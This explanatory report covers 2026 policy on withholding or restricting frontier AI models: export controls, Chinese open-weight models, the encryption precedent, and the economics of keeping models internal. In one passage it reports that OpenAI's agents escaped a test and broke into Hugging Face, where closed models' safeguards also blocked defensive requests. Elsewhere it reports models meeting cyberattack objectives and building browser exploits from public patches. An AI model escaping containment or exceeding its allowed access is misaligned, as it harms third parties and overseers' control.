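Attacks are cheap to run through a hosted model. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes a test on two simulated company networks by Vals, a company that evaluates models. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved users met about 81 per cent of the objectives,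 at $17 to $46 an attempt. DeepSeek's open model met 73 per cent, at $2 to $3 an attempt. On the harder network, where the model had to get from one company into another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attacker could make about ten attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's, and so may accept its lower score.

The hardware matters more to governments that want a system nobody else can switch off. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries. A European ministry can download K3, but if it rents American machines to run the model, it still depends on an American supplier.

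### Foreign governments after June

The June export order cut off foreign customers without warning, and some politicians immediately saw a risk in depending on foreign technology. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes Bruno Retaillau, a candidate for the French presidency, who said that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers and hospitals were trying out. In an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, Elly Rostoum told allied governments that building on American frontier AI leaves them at Washington's mercy.

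These calls began before the order, which strengthened them. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed a package to build up Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI, and Canada had published a strategy with similar aims in the week before the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the releases as responses to Washington, but only the marketing could have been, since training a model takes much longer than a day. They have better evidence in a slower development: Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates now build on Alibaba's open Qwen models.

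In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to Britain's AISI until American testers had finished with them, according to a Politico story that Kelly (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, which seems inconsistent with Rostoum's account that British testers reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The exclusion was temporary, since AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

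Even a delay of weeks does harm, because AISI cannot warn British banks and hospitals about a model it has not seen, and the US government loses a second opinion from one of the few public bodies able to give one.

### American companies and Chinese models

American firms have turned to Chinese open models too, mostly to save money. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60 per cent of the tokens American customers sent through it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's users are not typical of American business, but the figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. In Europe, the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models and said its coding costs fell by 90 per cent, according to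 Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

Restrictions also played some part. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face last summer, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used Z.ai's open model instead, according to the Japanese site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported the findings of a seven-month investigation. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the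 main ones, which would have the government ban Chinese models from its own systems and from federal contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and stop paying for them with cybersecurity grants.

The chairmen found no American open model with the price and performance that companies want. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also recommended a national programme to build some, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is the best idea in the report but finds the report's account of the security risks vague. Ergo came out 11 days later, about three months behind the leading Chinese model on Raschka's measure.

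The recommendations do not cover private companies outside sensitive work, and a wider ban would be hard to enforce. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that the First Amendment might protect models that anyone can download. Pressure may lead some companies to drop Chinese models without a ban. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk.

### The encryption precedent

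The United States has tried to keep software from foreigners before. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition so that American intelligence could go on reading foreign communications. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key takes longer to guess. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, short enough for the NSA to break. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else.

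The US limit on encryption exports weakened for several reasons. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a 40-bit message in eight days on about 120 ordinary workstations. People abroad already had strong encryption, because the American program PGP had spread over the internet, and its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could legally export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales for nothing, and courts had begun to treat source code as speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption after a single review.

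Much of this is familiar from 2026, including the foreign alternatives and the lost customers. The encryption limits also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the old export-strength keys, which programmers had never removed.

The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models best, because they spread as files just as PGP did. It fits a model like Fable 5 less well. A good programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper and run it on any home computer, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build and needs a rack of scarce chips to run. Encryption software also stayed useful for longer. A foreigner who got PGP in 1991 needed nothing better for years, but the best attackers and defenders have already moved on from a year-old model.

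Delay therefore matters more for AI than it did for encryption. Slowing the spread of encryption by six months would have gained the NSA almost nothing, but the same delay for a model that finds software flaws has some benefit if people fix the flaws in the meantime.

### When a short delay is enough

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* provides the best evidence that the limits hold. It compares 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The American firms each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month than expected from the comparison, more than double their earlier rate. They took no longer than before to fix flaws that others reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent.

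That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell mostly because more flaws were disclosed. The study does show that publishing so many more flaws did not lead attackers to exploit a larger number, which was a reasonable fear. The size of the gain is also uncertain. A summary carried by Mediafax puts it at about 40 per cent compared with 26 large firms outside China.

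Whether a delay is long enough depends on the system. A rough test is:

time to spare = lag − time to find the flaw − time to fix it − time for users to install the fix

Take a lag of 195 days, about Epoch AI's figure for hacking. If a browser maker needs 30 days to find a flaw, 10 to repair it and 14 to update most users, it finishes with 141 days to spare. A hospital scanner that needs 30 days, 120 days and a year is 320 days too late. (The repair times are invented.)

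The dangerous period is between a repair's publication and its installation, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox repairs that were already public but had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders could publish repairs at less risk when only approved defenders had a model that could do this. Now that an open model can do it, they will not have that protection for Firefox's next flaw, and the remedy is to ship updates faster.

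By October the backlog was becoming public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws called "Black October" and reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were patching. A longer head start would have spread that work over more months, but only for the firms on the list. Outside researchers, who were not on the list, reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in the listed firms' software and moved on to other companies' code. Huawei and Lenovo had to use weaker models, though people in many countries, including the United States, use Lenovo's laptops.

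## Whether a model could be kept from the public altogether

The restrictions of 2026 either allowed some outside users or ended within months. Under a complete restriction, a developer would keep a finished frontier model for internal use or share it with only one government. A company would choose this only if the model were worth more for internal use than for sale. A government that wanted a complete restriction would have to pay the company for the lost sales or force it to give them up.

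### Keeping or selling

A developer can spend an hour of chip time answering customers. It can also let its own staff use the model in that hour to write code, run experiments and produce training data. Keeping the model pays when:

value of an hour of research > revenue from an hour of serving customers

According to its accounts, Anthropic earned about $5.50 for each dollar of serving cost in the first half of 2026, after partner fees and marketing. At that ratio, a rack that rents for $288 an hour would bring in roughly $1,600 an hour. Research would have to be worth more than that to be a better use of the rack.

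Outsiders cannot measure the value of an hour of research computing. But Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and internal use while it was turning customers away, so it must have expected many of those hours to be worth more than the lost sales. It expected to earn most of that return by selling later models, however. A company that never sold access would need another way to turn research into income, such as designing drugs.

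Research and serving customers also both have diminishing returns. A company runs its most promising experiments first and sells first to the customers willing to pay the most, so it does best by dividing its chips between the two uses. It would keep a model entirely to itself only if even the least useful hour of chip time spent on research were worth more than an hour sold to its highest-paying customer.

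Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out the sales side for a company without competitors. In their model, customers pay more for a better model, but a larger model costs more to serve. Once training is over, its cost no longer affects the decision, and the company sells some tokens if the keenest customer would pay more than the serving cost. Their model leaves out internal use, but multiplying the serving cost by the value of research per dollar of chip time adds it. The company then sells nothing only if:

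value of research per dollar of chip time > highest price per token ÷ serving cost per token

The hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model cost $4 to $8 per million output tokens on a busy rack. At Fable 5.2's price of $40, research would have to return $5 to $10 for every dollar of chip time before the company stopped selling. At the $125 that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, it would have to return $16 to $31.

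Hao and Merrill also find that developers spend more on training than the model's default assumption about demand can justify. The spending would make sense if customers will pay almost proportionally more for better AI models, or if those models bring benefits the calculation omits, such as faster research.

Anthropic wants faster research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing as a plan to have AI build its own successors and a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and by September Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code. Neither figure shows that research went four times faster, because experiments still take time and chips.

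### Scarce chips, rivals and smaller models

A company with plenty of chips can serve customers and do all the research it wants, so keeping a model secret loses revenue without freeing up computing power it needs. When chips are scarce, serving customers leaves less computing time for research. In March 2026 OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, which was reportedly costing about $1 million a day and had earned $2.1 million in total. OpenAI said it needed the chips for coding and business customers and for an unreleased model.

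R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners partly because chips were scarce. The evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre in May and put Fable 5 on general sale in June at less than half of Mythos Preview's price, which fits the suggestion. But Anthropic had also finished new safeguards by then, and Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a good enough reason for the limit.

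Keeping a model secret costs a developer more when rivals are releasing theirs. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his first essay on slowing the frontier down. Secrecy does have one competitive advantage, since rivals cannot distil a secret model. But this advantage is worth most while nobody else has a comparable model, which is also when customers would pay the most to use the model.

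A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping its largest model private and selling a smaller one trained on the larger one's outputs. If the small model needs a fifth of the chip time per token and sells at half the price, each hour of chip time brings in two and a half times as much revenue. A company short of chips might prefer this arrangement even if nobody worried about misuse, and the public would not know how much better the private model was.

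The arrangement weakens when a rival sells its own largest model, because customers with hard problems will switch. Competition seems to have weakened it in 2026. Anthropic now sells the public the same underlying model it gives its most trusted users, but with filters.

### The bills that push Anthropic to sell

Anthropic has also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. After Anthropic's first filing in October, Tom's Hardware added up the named contracts and reached roughly $800 billion. That total is higher than the $518 billion reported elsewhere because it mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. In the amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly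 revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports.

The five largest contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year at full delivery, about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The contracts differ in how easily Anthropic could leave them:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Only if Broadcom defaults |
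| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic's customers have far more freedom than the company does. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could raise the risk of default.

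Anthropic must pay most of these bills whether its chips serve customers or run experiments, so the bills do not change how the two uses compare in value per hour. But the company needs cash on particular dates, and research on a secret model may not produce any for years.

Anthropic could still survive without sales for some time. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Ignoring other changes since June, that makes $213 billion, enough to pay $103 billion a year for about two years. Ending the SpaceX contract would save about $37 billion a year and make the money last about three years, before salaries and other costs.

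Shareholders would have trouble objecting, because a single founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders could therefore decide to withhold every new model, but suppliers and lenders would eventually stop them. The company could easily afford to withhold one model for a few months.

### What exclusivity would cost a government

A government could remove this financial pressure by replacing the lost sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Subtracting serving costs, partner fees and marketing at first-half rates leaves about $45 billion. The payment should fall between these two annual figures, since Anthropic would save the partner fees but still owe most of its chip bill. It would also rise over time, because revenue is growing and increased by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters.

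The United States spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on defence, so it could afford such a payment, but it would cover only one company. To keep the same abilities from the public, the government would also have to pay or restrain OpenAI, Google and the others, and it would still face open-weight rivals.

A government that only wants to use the best model can do so far more cheaply than by keeping it from the public. At Fable 5.2's list price, $1 billion buys 25 trillion output tokens. Reserving some abilities for approved users costs the developer little, because it can sell the filtered model to everyone else at full price. Early access also costs less than withholding a model altogether. If a single new model had caused the whole $5.4 billion rise in quarterly revenue, a one-month delay would have cost $1.8 billion in sales.

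| What the government gets | Rough cost to replace lost sales |
|---|---|
| Exclusive use of all Anthropic's models | $45 billion to $68 billion a year |
| One month's head start on one major model | At most about $1.8 billion |
| Some abilities reserved for approved users | Mainly the cost of filters and the sales they prevent |
| Ordinary use | The list price, or less |

Exclusive access therefore makes sense only for a government that wants to deny the model to others. Even then, paying for it would be hard to justify if another company could sell a similar model within months.

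### The government as a customer

President Trump approached AI models as a customer in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and from several suppliers. He also ordered them to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff, which implies that the public was ahead.

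He also told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system their missions depend on. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. Agencies may develop their own AI where commercial products do not meet their needs. The public text does not tell them to buy exclusive rights to a commercial model, but it provides for a classified annex.

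The memorandum followed a long dispute with Anthropic. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company launched Claude models for national security agencies in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract in July. Claude then became the first frontier model approved to run on the government's classified networks. In August Anthropic offered Claude to the US government for $1, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025), a Greek version of a Reuters report.

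Relations broke down because Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which led to the supply-chain-risk label. The August ruling held that one of the department's designations was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz noted the odd timing in April, when the government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products just as the company announced a model that could find flaws in nearly all important software.

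The government's behaviour is fairly good evidence that it did not want a monopoly on Claude at that point. It wanted to use the model without the developer's conditions, and when it could not, it tried to drop Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic could refuse because it had so many other customers. A developer that sold its best model only to the state would have much less power to set limits, and the state would probably want its own copy of the weights so that the developer could not cut it off.

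### Models already at work inside laboratories

Developers already use unreleased models. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had "widely used" Mythos Preview in the later stages of its development. OpenAI's researchers used its programming tool Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

The public first learned of Mythos from a leak. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), Amodei dates the decision to hold the model back to February, and *Fortune* revealed its existence at the end of March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The secret therefore lasted at most about two months after the decision. How long such secrets usually last cannot be inferred from this one case, because outsiders never hear of the ones that are kept.

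Outsiders looking for an undisclosed model would have to rely on indirect signs, each of which could mean something else:

| Sign | Other explanation |
|---|---|
| A company moves chips from customers to internal work | It is training a new model or running ordinary experiments |
| A company closes a popular product to free up chips | The product was losing money |
| A small public model suddenly improves | The developer found better data or training methods |
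| A company announces a result that no public model can match | It used a public model for much longer, or with expert help |

Watching the largest data centres is not enough either. Ord points out that companies usually need to train a model in one place but can run it across many smaller sites.

A better measure would be the share of a company's computing power used to run its internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report this share, along with how long models work without human direction, how many employees can use them, and whether human experts review changes to training systems. It also proposes that developers update their benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major change to an internal model. Competitors could learn of a training run from a public report on computing months before the model's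 release, so developers could give the exact figures to regulators and publish a summary.

The law already requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 makes developers assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires private reports to regulators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or test other AI systems. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies exactly what developers must reveal about internal models or what they must publish. The EU's duties apply only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that never goes on sale there.

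A developer covered by SB 53 could lawfully keep a model from the public, but not hide a catastrophic risk posed by the model when reporting to California. Discovering a false report would still depend on a leak, an inspection or a careful regulator.

Amodei wants federal law to go further by requiring companies to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, and to give independent assessors working inside them the same access as employees. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This rule would weaken the case for secrecy, because during the wait a developer could sell access to the new model but could not use it to speed up work on the next one.

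### Four possible outcomes

The costs below use Anthropic as the example, because its accounts are public.

| Outcome | Cost | Legal basis | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | $45 billion to $68 billion a year if it covers every model | The company's own choice; the government has no clear power to impose it on Americans | Until a rival offers the same abilities, probably within months |
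| Long delay, such as six months | Up to about $14 billion in sales each quarter if every new model came out late | The company's own choice, or an export order of doubtful legality that covers only foreigners | As long as the lead over rivals, unless a law binds them all |
| Reduced public version | Filters, monitoring and some lost customers | The company's terms of service | Years, if the filters hold and open-weight rivals stay behind |
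| Brief review, such as 30 days | Up to about $1.8 billion in sales per major launch | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary | Indefinite, since each new model can get its own review |

Permanent secrecy is the least likely outcome for any particular model, because after a year or two it would no longer be at the frontier and hiding it would protect little. It would be easier for a company to always keep its best model private by releasing each model only when it had a better one. If AI doubled the speed of research, a four-month gap between the company's best internal and public models would contain roughly twice as much progress.

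Developers have delayed releases for months, but those delays ended. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Mowshowitz considers Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer withheld from the public at launch, and Anthropic was selling a version of it after about four months. The $14 billion estimate assumes the loss of all sales from models less than six months old, which make up more than 80 per cent of the total. Many customers would probably keep using older models, especially if every developer had to wait. An industry-wide delay would therefore cost each company much less than a delay it chose alone, but Congress would have to impose it, and foreign developers could ignore it.

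The reduced public version is the easiest to sustain, and Anthropic has used it for each release from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The company gets the full price from nearly all its customers, and the government and approved defenders can use the abilities blocked for the public. The filters that block those abilities are the weak point. If someone finds a general way around them, the company must fix them quickly or withdraw the model, and users will keep any dangerous answers they already have.

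A brief review is the cheapest way to keep a model from everyone outside the review, and it gives officials time to test the model. But it depends on companies agreeing to take part and on the President keeping the order in place. The next President could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.
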